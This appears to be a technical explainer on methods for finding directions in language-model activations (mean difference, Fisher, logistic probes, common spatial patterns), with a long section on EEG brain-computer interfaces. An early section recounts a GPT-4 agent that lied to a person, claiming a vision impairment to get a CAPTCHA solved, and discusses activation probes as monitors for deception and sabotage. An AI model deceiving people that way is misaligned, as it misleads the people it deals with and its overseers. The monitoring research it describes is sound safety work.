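# Covariance-contrast directions and mean-difference probes in language models

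## Four ways to draw a direction between two sets of activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector has about 4,000 entries. Many properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. A direction is a unit vector w, and projecting an activation h onto it gives a number, the score wᵀh. Along a good direction, the score might be high when a statement is true and low when it is false, or high when the model is about to refuse a request.

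Researchers usually find a direction by comparing two sets of activations, one with a property and one without. Most methods compare the averages of the two sets. Others compare how the sets spread around their averages, an approach used for decades in brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands. Covariance matrices and eigenvectors appear in both kinds of method, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can give completely different directions on the same data.

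### What the directions are for

Safety researchers look for directions tied to truthfulness, deception or refusal because a model's text can mislead. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent wrote in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person it had a vision impairment. Someone reading only the messages would have missed the lie, but a classifier applied to the model's activations might catch it, provided those activations represent the statement as false.

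Such a classifier is a probe. Running one takes little extra compute because the model has already computed its activations while processing the text, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Using a second language model of similar ability as the monitor can double the cost. Google DeepMind now runs probes of this kind in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. For sabotage and deception, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that outperformed every text monitor limited to the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost.

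The two sets of activations must be constructed carefully. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) study deception by turning each of 306 true facts into two conversations, one that opens with an instruction to be honest and one that opens with an instruction to be deceptive. In both, the assistant begins to state the same fact, and the text stops five words before the end, where the statement could still turn out true or false. The probe uses only the activations over those identical words, so any difference between the sets must come from the instruction, carried forward by the model's attention.

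Directions can also be used for steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. A direction that works well for reading a property may not work well for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in any of three models.

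The usual grade for a probe is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one activation at random from each class. AUROC is the chance that the positive one gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. In the notation of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a paper on removing private attributes from image embeddings, that is

AUROC = Pr[s(h₊) > s(h₋)] + ½ Pr[s(h₊) = s(h₋)],

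where s is the score, h₊ a random positive example and h₋ a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or shifting them changes nothing. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy for that reason. Accuracy needs a cut-off, and a logistic probe and a mean difference put their zero points in different places, so no cut-off means the same thing for both.

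### Contrasts of means

The **mean difference** between classes A and B is Δμ = μ_A − μ_B, the average activation of class A minus that of class B. It needs no training, and on matched pairs the subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this vector is also the steering vector in contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, and, up to a scale factor, the refusal direction. The mean difference doesn't account for how much activations vary within each class, so a coordinate with a large shift and a lot of noise gets more weight than one with a slightly smaller shift and almost no noise.

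The **logistic probe** is a classifier that turns an activation h into a probability σ(wᵀh + b), where σ is the logistic function. Training chooses w and b to minimize the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. Kramár and colleagues start with the simplest version as a baseline, averaging wᵀh over every token of the prompt at a layer in the middle of the model.

The **Fisher discriminant** starts from the mean difference and corrects it for noise. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the covariance matrices of the two classes, each computed around its own class mean, and let Σ_W be their average, weighted by class size. This is the within-class covariance, and wᵀΣ_W w is the variance of the score within a class. Fisher's direction is

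w_F = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

which maximizes (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w), the squared gap between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes. If the coordinates are independent, the formula simply divides each coordinate's shift by its variance. When they are correlated, the picture that Marks and Tegmark give is easier to hold on to. Multiply every activation by Σ_W^(−1/2), so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This step is whitening. Now take the mean difference in the whitened space and project onto it:

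(Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)ᵀ(Σ_W^(−1/2)h) = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h.

The Fisher discriminant is the mean difference after whitening. The two coincide without whitening only if Σ_W is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the activations form a round cloud within each class. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) note in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that the cloud is far from round at about 4,000 dimensions.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them with a higher AUROC than Fisher's. Under the same assumption, the logistic probe has the same direction as Fisher's. Marks and Tegmark prove this by whitening again. In the whitened space the classes are two round clouds of equal size, so by symmetry the best logistic direction is the line between their centres, and undoing the whitening turns that line into Σ⁻¹Δμ. The five methods here therefore give only four directions.

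The agreement holds for unlimited data. A covariance matrix in 4,000 dimensions has about eight million distinct entries, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than dimensions. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so they must first shrink it toward a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity, a step called shrinkage. With so few examples, a logistic probe can separate its training data perfectly, and as its penalty on large weights goes to zero, its direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, as Sadeghi and Becker note. The two methods can therefore give quite different directions.

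Fisher's correction can make a direction harder to interpret, because it can turn the direction away from the feature it detects. Suppose that, in two dimensions, truth moves an activation along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature with very large variance moves it along (1, 1). The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the truth direction. The Fisher discriminant is close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the unrelated feature exactly. The discriminant detects truth better than the mean difference does, but it points about 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark use a similar scenario to argue against reading a logistic probe's weights as "the truth direction". In their own experiments, they apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and otherwise use the plain mean difference.

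### Contrasts of spread

None of the methods above can detect a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average. For example, suppose a model that lies about quantities overstates half the time and understates the other half, and one coordinate of its activations records the signed error. The average of that coordinate is zero for both lies and honest answers, but its variance is much larger for lies.

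**Common spatial patterns (CSP)** is the standard tool for this kind of difference in brain-computer interfaces. It looks for the direction that maximizes the ratio of the two variances,

wᵀΣ_A w / wᵀΣ_B w.

Setting the gradient of the ratio to zero gives

Σ_A w = λΣ_B w,

a generalized eigenproblem. Each solution w comes with a number λ, and λ is the variance ratio along w. Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis*, explain how to read the solutions. There are as many as there are dimensions. A large λ marks a direction where class A spreads more, and a λ near zero marks one where class B does, so both ends of the list are useful. Three directions from each end often suffice in their experience. Their score is the logarithm of the projected signal's power, which for a centred signal is its variance over an EEG trial of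 a few seconds.

**Contrastive PCA** subtracts the two matrices instead of dividing them as CSP does. Its direction is the top eigenvector of Σ_A − rΣ_B, the unit vector that maximizes class A's variance minus r times class B's variance. Abid, Zhang and colleagues designed it for exploring data (*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, 2017). In one demonstration, they superimpose handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of largest variance in a single dataset, mostly picks up variation in the grass. Using a separate set of grass photographs as class B, with r = 2, removes the shared grass variation, and the zeros and ones form two clusters. At r = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on class A, and as r grows it moves toward directions in which class B hardly varies.

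CSP and contrastive PCA are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Blankertz and colleagues show that CSP's solutions also come from maximizing

wᵀ(Σ_A − Σ_B)w / wᵀ(Σ_A + Σ_B)w.

The numerator is the quantity that contrastive PCA maximizes at r = 1. Unlike contrastive PCA, CSP divides this quantity by the total variance along the direction.

The resemblance between CSP and the Fisher discriminant is more misleading. Cohen (2021), in *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction*, observes that generalized eigenproblems underlie both, and this is true. Fisher's direction is the solution of

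ΔμΔμᵀw = λΣ_W w

with the one eigenvalue that is not zero. But the matrix on the left contains only the means. Covariance enters on the right, as a correction for noise. In CSP there are covariances on both sides and the means are gone. Give the two classes the same mean and Fisher's formula returns the zero vector, however much their spreads differ. If instead they share a covariance matrix, CSP has nothing to maximize, however far apart the means are.

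### One dataset, four directions

The following example uses four independent Gaussian coordinates and two classes of equal size, A and B. Class B has mean zero in every coordinate. The table lists class A's mean shift, the variances, and the three quantities the methods compute from them.

| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift (A minus B) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
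| Variance in A | 1 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| Variance in B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 80 |
| Within-class variance | 1 | 5 | 25 | 90 |
| Shift ÷ within-class variance | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Variance ratio, A ÷ B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Variance difference, A − B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

The linear scores need one formula. If a score is Gaussian in both classes, with the same variance σ² and averages Δ apart, then the gap between a random A score and a random B score is Gaussian with mean Δ and variance 2σ². The chance that this gap is positive is

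AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = Δ/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (Sadeghi and Becker use the same relation in reverse, to turn an AUROC into a distance.)

*Mean difference.* The direction is (2, 0, 3, 0), left unnormalized because length does not affect ranking. The score is 2x₁ + 3x₃. Its class means differ by 2·2 + 3·3 = 13, and its variance is 4·1 + 9·25 = 229, so d′ = 13/√229 = 0.86 and the AUROC is 0.73. Coordinate 3 gets the larger weight because its mean shifts more, but it also contributes nearly all of the variance (225 of 229).

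*Fisher discriminant.* Dividing the shifts by the within-class variances gives the direction (2, 0, 0.12, 0). Along it, the class averages are 2·2 + 0.12·3 = 4.36 apart. The within-class variance is 4·1 + 0.0144·25 = 4.36, which always equals the distance between the averages under Fisher's scaling. So d′ = √4.36 = 2.09 and the AUROC is 0.93. Coordinate 1 alone would reach 0.92. Almost all of the gain over the mean difference comes from giving coordinate 3 less weight.

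With unlimited data, the *logistic probe* finds the Fisher direction exactly, even though the classes have different covariance matrices. It gives zero weight to coordinates 2 and 4, which have the same average in both classes and are independent of the rest, because any weight on them would add noise to the score and raise the loss. Coordinates 1 and 3 have the same variances in both classes, so Marks and Tegmark's theorem applies to them.

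*CSP.* Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and the eigenvalues are the variance ratios 1, 9, 1 and 1.25. CSP picks coordinate 2. Because CSP ignores the means, it finds no difference between the sets on coordinate 1, which has an eigenvalue of 1, although a probe could get 0.92 there.

Contrastive PCA with r = 1 has the variance differences as its eigenvalues, which are 0, 8, 0 and 20. It picks coordinate 4, where the variances of 100 and 80 have the largest difference but a ratio of only 1.25.

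Scoring the data along CSP's coordinate 2 by the value of x₂ gives an AUROC of 0.50, because both classes are symmetric around zero and a random A value is as likely to fall below a random B value as above it. More generally, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant one on any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. If the class means are equal, a linear predictor has the same average output for every class, so always predicting that value does at least as well.

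The theorem is about loss, and He and colleagues add a warning about AUROC. When the two classes have equal means, a logistic probe trained to its optimum gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the training set is exactly 0.5. Another linear score may still rank the classes well. For example, suppose class B always scores 0, while class A scores +1 nine times in ten and −9 the tenth time. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.9. Equal means rule out a useful linear ranking only under a further condition, such as both classes being symmetric about their shared mean.

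Squaring the score recovers the signal. Write x₂ = 3z in class A and x₂ = z′ in class B, with z and z′ independent standard normals. The squared score ranks the pair correctly when |3z| > |z′|, that is, when |z′/z| < 3. The ratio of two independent standard normals follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

AUROC = (2/π) arctan 3 = 0.80.

Contrastive PCA picks coordinate 4, which has the largest difference in variance. The same formula gives (2/π) arctan √1.25 = 0.54 for this coordinate, so even with the right score it is barely better than guessing.

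An alarm that fires when x₂ exceeds 2 flags 25% of class A and only 2% of class B, even though the score's AUROC is 0.50. But another 25% of class A sits below −2, and a linear score ranks those examples as the least A-like in the dataset. The gains and losses cancel over all cut-offs. An alarm that fires when |x₂| > 2 covers both tails and flags 50% of class A and 5% of class B.

For Gaussian classes the ideal score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and here it works out, up to a constant, as

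2x₁ + 0.12x₃ + 0.44x₂² + 0.00125x₄².

The linear part matches the Fisher discriminant digit for digit. The squared part covers the coordinates that CSP and contrastive PCA selected, with very unequal weights. A monitor built only on linear probes would miss coordinate 2 completely, and one built only on covariance contrasts would miss coordinate 1.

The sign of a CSP direction is arbitrary, because if w solves the CSP equation, so does −w. This doesn't affect detection, which uses the squared projection. But steering by adding w to an activation requires choosing a sign, and a difference in spread doesn't determine which one to use. Adding a fixed vector also shifts all the activations equally, so it doesn't change their spread.

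Two of the four directions, contrastive PCA and the mean difference, also depend on the units of measurement. Dividing coordinate 4 by 10 reduces its variances to 1 and 0.8 and the difference between them from 20 to 0.2, so contrastive PCA switches to coordinate 2. Dividing coordinate 3 by 5 changes the mean difference to (2, 0, 0.6, 0), which scores 0.93, as good as the Fisher discriminant. Such changes don't affect CSP or the Fisher discriminant. Blankertz and colleagues prove that any invertible linear transformation of the data leaves CSP's classification results unchanged.

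Contrastive PCA also requires a choice of r. The quantity it maximizes is 9 − r along coordinate 2 and 100 − 80r along coordinate 4, and these are equal at r = 91/79, about 1.15. The method picks coordinate 4 below that value and coordinate 2 above it, so raising r from 1 by about 15% replaces a direction that scores 0.54 with one that scores 0.80. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) reports the same sensitivity on real data. Its simple model of signal plus noise implies that r = 1 is best, but larger values often do better in practice. Abid and colleagues avoid committing to one value by trying 40 values of r between 0.1 and 1,000, grouping the resulting subspaces by similarity and showing the analyst one plot from each of a few groups. That is reasonable for exploring data, but a monitor needs a single value, and a developer who has labelled examples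 for choosing r could use them to train a probe directly.

### What centring decides

The covariances so far were computed around each class's own mean. This choice is easy to overlook in code, but it determines what a covariance contrast can detect.

Suppose both classes have the same covariance Σ and differ only in their means. Subtract class B's mean from everything. Class B is now centred, and its matrix of average squares and products is Σ. Class A still sits at Δμ, so its matrix is Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ. Feed these two matrices to CSP:

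(Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ)w = λΣw.

Try w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. The left side becomes Δμ + Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ), which is (1 + ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ, and the right side becomes λΔμ. So w is an eigenvector, with

λ = 1 + ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ.

The remaining solutions are the directions w with Δμᵀw = 0, all with λ = 1, so the top eigenvector of this "covariance contrast" is the Fisher discriminant. Contrastive PCA with r = 1 changes similarly. The difference of the two matrices is ΔμΔμᵀ, whose top eigenvector is the plain mean difference.

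Subtracting each class's own mean instead makes both matrices equal to Σ. The equation becomes Σw = λΣw and every eigenvalue is 1, so the eigenvalues don't distinguish any direction from the others. Subtracting the overall mean has the same result when the classes are balanced, because each class mean is then half of Δμ from the overall mean and both matrices gain the same extra term, ¼ΔμΔμᵀ. When the classes are unbalanced, the extra terms differ, and the eigenvalues again partly reflect the difference in means.

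In the four-coordinate example, leaving class A's offset in place adds new entries to each method's list of directions without displacing the top one. CSP's eigenvalues become 9 for coordinate 2, 5.36 for the Fisher discriminant, 1.25 for coordinate 4 and 1 for what remains. Contrastive PCA's are 20 for coordinate 4, 13 for the mean difference and 8 for coordinate 2. A researcher who keeps the top few directions would mix mean signals with variance signals, which need different scores. For example, squaring the Fisher score's distance from class B's mean lowers its AUROC from 0.93 to 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, because some of class B lies far from that mean on the side away from class A.

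The original methods centre the data first. Abid and colleagues centre both datasets, and Blankertz and colleagues centre every EEG trial. Cohen warns that if an offset remains, the solutions point along it instead of in the direction the analyst wants. With language models, the offset may be what the researcher wants to find, in which case an uncentred contrast is a good way to get the Fisher discriminant. But the result is not evidence that the model encodes the property in the spread of its activations.

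A quick way to check whether a large eigenvalue comes from the difference in means is to subtract each class's own mean, fit again, and see whether the eigenvalue is still large. Cohen points out that sampling noise scatters the eigenvalues around 1 even when the two true covariances are identical, with roughly half of them above 1, so the eigenvalue should be compared with the largest one obtained after shuffling the labels.

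## Common spatial patterns in brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface that reads imagined movements has to separate two classes of signal whose averages are both close to zero. The user sits still in a cap of electrodes and imagines moving the left or right hand, for example. The electrodes record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage at each electrode over time, and a classifier uses the EEG to infer which hand the user imagined moving. Researchers call this task motor imagery, and common spatial patterns (CSP) became a standard method for it.

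### Why an imagined movement changes a variance

When a patch of sensorimotor cortex is idle, many of its neurons oscillate in step, and their summed activity reaches the scalp as a faint wave at about 8–14 Hz, called the mu rhythm. The rhythm weakens when the patch starts to process a movement, an effect called event-related desynchronization. Blankertz and colleagues stress that imagining a movement is enough to cause this effect, as is intending one in paralysed patients. Each hand's area is on the opposite side of the brain, so the rhythm weakens over the right hemisphere for the left hand and vice versa.

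None of this changes the average voltage. A wave a·sin(2πft + φ) with amplitude a has a mean of zero over whole cycles and a mean square of a²/2, so halving the amplitude cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the mean at zero. Averaging over trials at a fixed moment after the cue also gives a mean near zero, because the phase φ differs from trial to trial and the peaks cancel the troughs. A band-pass filter, which keeps only a chosen range of frequencies, also removes any slow offset that might have given the classes different means. The variance of the filtered signal equals its power in that range. The mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and the logistic probe can barely separate the classes using a single sample of this signal.

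A single electrode shows the change poorly, because tissue and skull blur the brain's signals before they reach the scalp. In one simulation that Blankertz and colleagues cite, only half of what an electrode picked up came from sources within 3 cm. The visual cortex also produces its own, much stronger idle rhythm at 8–12 Hz. In one recording, an electrode over the right sensorimotor cortex showed a single peak near 9 Hz, which came from the visual cortex and was nearly identical for left-hand and right-hand imagery. A CSP direction computed from the same data revealed a second peak near 12 Hz that differed strongly between the two kinds of imagery.

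For example, suppose electrode 1 picks up the mu rhythm s plus the visual rhythm v, and electrode 2 picks up only v. The visual rhythm has variance 25 in both classes, and the mu rhythm has variance 4 in class A and 1 in class B. Electrode 1 then has variances of 29 and 26, a ratio of 1.12, which is hard to detect. The direction w = (1, −1) subtracts the visual rhythm exactly and leaves variances of 4 and 1. CSP finds this direction because no other has a larger ratio.

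The direction (1, −1) gives electrode 2 as much weight as electrode 1, although the mu rhythm never reaches electrode 2. To find where the rhythm does appear, multiply w by either class's covariance matrix. For class B,

Σ_B w = (26 − 25, 25 − 25) = (1, 0),

which is electrode 1 alone. EEG researchers call w a spatial filter and the vector (1, 0) its pattern, and they plot the pattern on a drawing of the head to check that it lies over the motor cortex. The same step applied to the Fisher discriminant gives Σ_W Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, so the mean difference is the Fisher discriminant's pattern. Anyone who wants to interpret a CSP direction in a language model should look at the pattern too, though there is no drawing of a head to plot it on.

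Even the pattern can be ambiguous. Suppose a direction has high variance when the user imagines moving a foot and low variance for the right hand, and its pattern is centered over the right hand's area. The rhythm there may have weakened during hand imagery, or it may have strengthened during foot imagery because the hand area was more relaxed than usual. Blankertz and colleagues point out that the variance ratio is the same in both cases. This doesn't harm classification, but it limits what a neuroscientist can infer from the direction.

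### The pipeline

The following steps and settings are those of the Berlin Brain-Computer Interface project, as Blankertz and colleagues describe them.

1. Record labelled trials. A cue on a screen tells the subject which movement to imagine for 3.5 seconds, while 55 electrodes record. The project collects 140 trials per class, though fewer would do.
2. Band-pass filter every electrode's signal, typically to 7–30 Hz, and cut out a window that starts about one second after the cue.
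3. Compute one covariance matrix per class. A trial is a matrix X with a row for each electrode and a column for each time sample. Centre each row and divide by the square root of the number of samples, and XXᵀ is the trial's covariance matrix. The class's matrix is the average over its trials.
4. Solve the generalized eigenproblem for the two matrices, which gives 55 directions.
5. Keep two or three directions from each end of the list of eigenvalues. With too few, the classifier misses part of the difference, and with too many it can overfit.
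6. Project each trial onto the directions that remain and compute log(wᵀXXᵀw), the logarithm of the variance over the trial. With six directions, the trial is now six numbers.
7. Train a Fisher discriminant on these numbers.

Step 6, the only nonlinear step in the pipeline, turns a difference in variance into a difference in means, which is why the pipeline can end with a classifier based on means. If class A has nine times the variance of class B along w, its log variance is higher by log 9 on average. The logarithm also makes the skewed distribution of variances roughly Gaussian, which suits the Fisher discriminant.

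In live use, the software repeatedly applies the same directions and weights to the most recent stretch of EEG, and the output moves a cursor. Accuracy depends a good deal on the frequency band and time window, and the best choice differs between people. Blankertz and colleagues trained on calibration data from 13 recordings and tested on one-second windows from the cursor task that followed. The error averaged 23.6% with the same settings for everyone, 20.0% when a simple search picked the band and window for each recording, and 17.9% when an experienced experimenter picked them by hand.

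### From clinical recordings to cursor control

Koles and colleagues introduced CSP to EEG research in 1990. According to *Real-Time EEG Analysis with Subject-Specific Spatial Patterns* (Guger, Ramoser and Pfurtscheller, 2000), it was first used to extract abnormal components from clinical recordings. Müller-Gerking, Pfurtscheller and Flyvbjerg (1999) applied it to single trials in *Designing optimal spatial filters for single-trial EEG classification in a movement task*. Using 56 channels, they distinguished left from right index-finger movements with accuracies of 84%, 90% and 94% in three subjects. Ramoser, Muller-Gerking and Pfurtscheller (2000) applied it to imagined movements in *Optimal spatial filtering of single trial EEG during imagined hand movement*, and their best results for three other subjects were 90.8%, 92.7% and 99.7%.

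Those analyses ran after recording ended, but Guger and colleagues tested whether CSP could work in real time. Their subjects were three young men who had done the task before. Each trial lasted eight seconds. An arrow pointing left or right appeared at second 3, and from second 4.25 a bar grew to the left or right according to the classifier's current output. The system recorded from 27 electrodes and filtered the signals to 8–30 Hz, and the classifier used four log variances computed over the most recent second. Most sessions had 160 trials. The first session gave no feedback and supplied the data for the initial directions. The researchers refitted the directions and the classifier between later sessions.

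Over three days, the lowest error fell from 18.8% in the first feedback session to 1.8% in the last for one subject, from about 50% to 6.8% for another, and from about 50% to 14% for the third. These errors were measured at whichever moment of the trial gave the best result, so they somewhat overstate the system's accuracy. The subjects were practising while the researchers refitted the software, so either could have contributed to the improvement. Still, an error of 1.8% on 160 trials is far too low to be due to chance, and the system achieved it using four numbers per second.

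Later work did not require experienced subjects. Blankertz, Losch and colleagues (2008) tested 14 people who had never used such a system, and report in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that 12 could control it in their first session, eight of them with more than 84% accuracy. Of the other two people, one stayed near chance at 53.6%, and the group could not train a reasonable classifier for the other. Some people have no mu rhythm visible at the scalp, so CSP would have no signal to extract. By contrast, the best subject in an earlier study wrote three German sentences by imagined movement alone, at 4.5 letters per minute including corrections.

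### CSP against newer methods

Small studies with different subjects and settings are hard to compare. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented 30 methods and ran them on 36 public datasets through a shared platform, MOABB (Mother of All BCI Benchmarks). Fourteen of the datasets contain motor imagery. The table gives several methods' average AUROC for distinguishing left-hand from right-hand imagery on ten datasets, and right-hand from feet imagery on nine.

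| Method | Left vs right hand | Right hand vs feet |
|---|---|---|
| Log variance of each electrode, Fisher discriminant | 0.731 | – |
| CSP, Fisher discriminant | 0.776 | 0.844 |
| Riemannian, nearest class average | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Riemannian, tangent space, elastic-net logistic regression | 0.821 | 0.881 |
| ShallowConvNet (neural network) | 0.780 | 0.836 |
| EEGNet (neural network) | 0.721 | 0.805 |

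The methods in the first two rows both feed log variances to a Fisher discriminant. The first computes them directly from the electrodes, while the second first combines the electrodes by solving the CSP eigenproblem, which adds about 0.045. Moving from CSP to the tangent-space method adds about as much again.

Riemannian methods skip the search for directions and work with each trial's whole covariance matrix. They take their name from the curved geometry they use to compare such matrices. The distance between two covariance matrices P₁ and P₂ is

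δ(P₁, P₂) = √(Σᵢ log² λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂. These are the same numbers that CSP computes, since P₁⁻¹P₂w = λw is the generalized eigenproblem P₂w = λP₁w in another form. In the four-coordinate example, the eigenvalues 9, 1, 1 and 1.25 give a distance of 2.21, nearly all of it from coordinate 2. Like CSP, the distance does not depend on the units of measurement.

The simplest Riemannian classifier assigns a trial to the class with the nearer average matrix. The tangent-space method whitens each trial's matrix with the overall average, takes the matrix logarithm, and uses all the distinct entries as inputs to an ordinary classifier. The classifier in the table is a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the weights and can set some of them to zero. With 22 electrodes, the method produces 253 numbers per trial, where CSP would keep four or six.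 With the 4,000 dimensions of a language model, it would produce about eight million, so although it beats CSP on EEG, it would be impractical here unless the number of dimensions were reduced first.

Chevallier and colleagues conclude that Riemannian methods outperform the rest on every dataset. That holds for their averages over families of methods, but one Riemannian method, the nearest-average classifier, does worse than CSP in both columns of the table. CSP came first on one left-against-right dataset, which had only ten trials per class in each session, the fewest of all. Differences between people are larger than any of these gaps. On a typical dataset, the standard deviation of CSP's AUROC across subjects and sessions was about 0.15.

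The benchmark put the neural networks at a disadvantage by running them with the settings from their original publications and without data augmentation, while tuning the other families for each dataset. The networks also need more data, typically over 150 trials per class. On a dataset with about 240 trials per class, ShallowConvNet scored 0.848 against CSP's 0.772, though the tangent-space method still led with 0.887. Every score in the benchmark overestimates performance in live use, because the researchers shuffled each session's trials before splitting them, so a classifier could train on trials recorded just before and after the ones it was tested on.

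### Many samples per trial

In the four-coordinate example, the squared score along CSP's direction reached an AUROC of only 0.80, despite a variance ratio of 9. EEG classifiers do well with much less favourable ratios because each trial contains hundreds of samples rather than one, and step 6 of the pipeline averages their squares.

The gain is easy to compute when the samples are independent. Let each trial supply n Gaussian samples with mean zero, with variance ρ in class A and 1 in class B, and let the score be the mean of their squares. A trial from class A outranks one from class B when ρ times one average of n squared standard normals exceeds another such average. The ratio of two such averages follows an F distribution with n and n degrees of freedom, so

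AUROC = Pr(F < ρ).

For n = 2 this is simply ρ/(1 + ρ).

| Independent samples per trial | Ratio 9 | Ratio 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| 100 | over 0.9999 | 0.87 |

At a ratio of 9, ten samples are enough to separate the classes almost perfectly. At a ratio of 1.25, classification is hardly better than guessing with one sample but becomes useful with a hundred.

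Neighbouring EEG samples are correlated, so a window contains fewer independent samples than recorded ones. As a rule of thumb, a signal confined to a band B hertz wide has about 2BT independent values in T seconds. Guger and colleagues recorded 128 samples per second, but in a 22 Hz band, a one-second window contains at most about 44 independent samples. If most of the power is in a peak 4 Hz wide, it contains about eight. Eight would still give 0.997 at a ratio of 9, but at smaller ratios the loss matters. In their experiment, shortening the window from 1 second to 750 milliseconds or less reduced accuracy for all three subjects, while lengthening it to 1.5 or 2 seconds changed little. One likely reason for the plateau is that the strength of the rhythm varies between trials of the same class, which a longer window does not change.

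Whether a covariance contrast can work as well on a language model depends on how many samples each example supplies. If a researcher keeps one activation per statement, such as the one at the last token, the first row of the table applies. The covariance matrix then describes variation across statements, and a single statement has no variance to measure. A long response supplies an activation for every token, but averaging wᵀh over the tokens, as the baseline probe of Kramár and colleagues does, cancels a signal that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Averaging (wᵀh)² would keep that signal.

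More tokens help only if the signal varies from token to token. For example, the error coordinate of the model that overstates some quantities and understates others might stay at +3 throughout one lie and at −3 throughout another. Its variance would be 9 across lies but zero within each lie. Centring each trial separately, as the EEG pipeline does in step 3, would erase the signal. Centring on the class average would preserve it, but all the tokens in a lie would have the same value and count as one sample.

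## How common spatial patterns overfit and drift, and what repaired them

Researchers estimate CSP's two covariance matrices from a short calibration recording. The recording may contain too few trials for the number of electrodes, a loose electrode may swamp a few trials with noise, or the user's brain activity may change after calibration. Researchers have proposed dozens of repairs, many of which mainly helped people for whom CSP had worked badly.

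### What CSP finds in pure noise

Suppose that imagining a movement had no effect on the EEG, so that both classes had exactly the same covariance matrix. Every true variance ratio would be 1. Wachter derived in 1980 how far the ratios in a finite sample would scatter around that value. Let c₁ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of independent samples in class A, and c₂ the same quantity for class B, both below 1. When the dimensions and samples are numerous, the sample ratios fill the interval

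((1 − h)/(1 − c₂))² ≤ λ ≤ ((1 + h)/(1 − c₂))², with h² = c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂.

*Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (2015) states the law without assuming the data are Gaussian, and *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics* (2022) adds that in the limit no ratio falls outside the interval. The shared covariance matrix can take any form because it cancels out of the ratios.

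If each class has twice as many independent samples as there are dimensions, then c₁ = c₂ = ½ and h = √0.75 = 0.866, and the interval runs from (0.134/0.5)² = 0.07 to (1.866/0.5)² = 13.9. CSP would therefore return a direction along which class A appears to have nearly fourteen times the variance of class B, although the true ratio is 1. By the arctangent formula used for the four-coordinate example, the squared score along this direction has an AUROC of (2/π) arctan √13.9 = 0.83 on the calibration data but 0.50 on new data. The calibration AUROC is higher than the 0.80 for coordinate 2, whose true variance ratio is 9.

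CSP overfits because it searches over directions. With 55 electrodes and 110 samples per class, the sample variance ratio along a direction chosen in advance would lie between about 0.7 and 1.45 95% of the time. CSP examines every direction in the 55-dimensional space and keeps the one with the most extreme ratio, where chance has inflated class A's variance and deflated class B's.

The variance ratio is inflated mainly by its denominator, because class B's sample variance can be far too small by chance. With two samples per dimension and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9. If only class A's matrix had to be estimated, the largest ratio would be 2.9. If only class B's did, it would be 11.7, the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue. With fewer samples than dimensions, some directions have a sample variance of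 exactly zero, so the ratio is infinite.

The interval narrows slowly with more data. The last column of the table gives the smallest true ratio that would produce a sample ratio above the noise if only one direction differed between the classes.

| Independent samples per dimension, each class | Sample ratios when all true ratios are 1 | Smallest true ratio that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 to 13.9 | 3.7 |
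| 5 | 0.25 to 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.39 to 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.52 to 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 1.3 | 1.15 |

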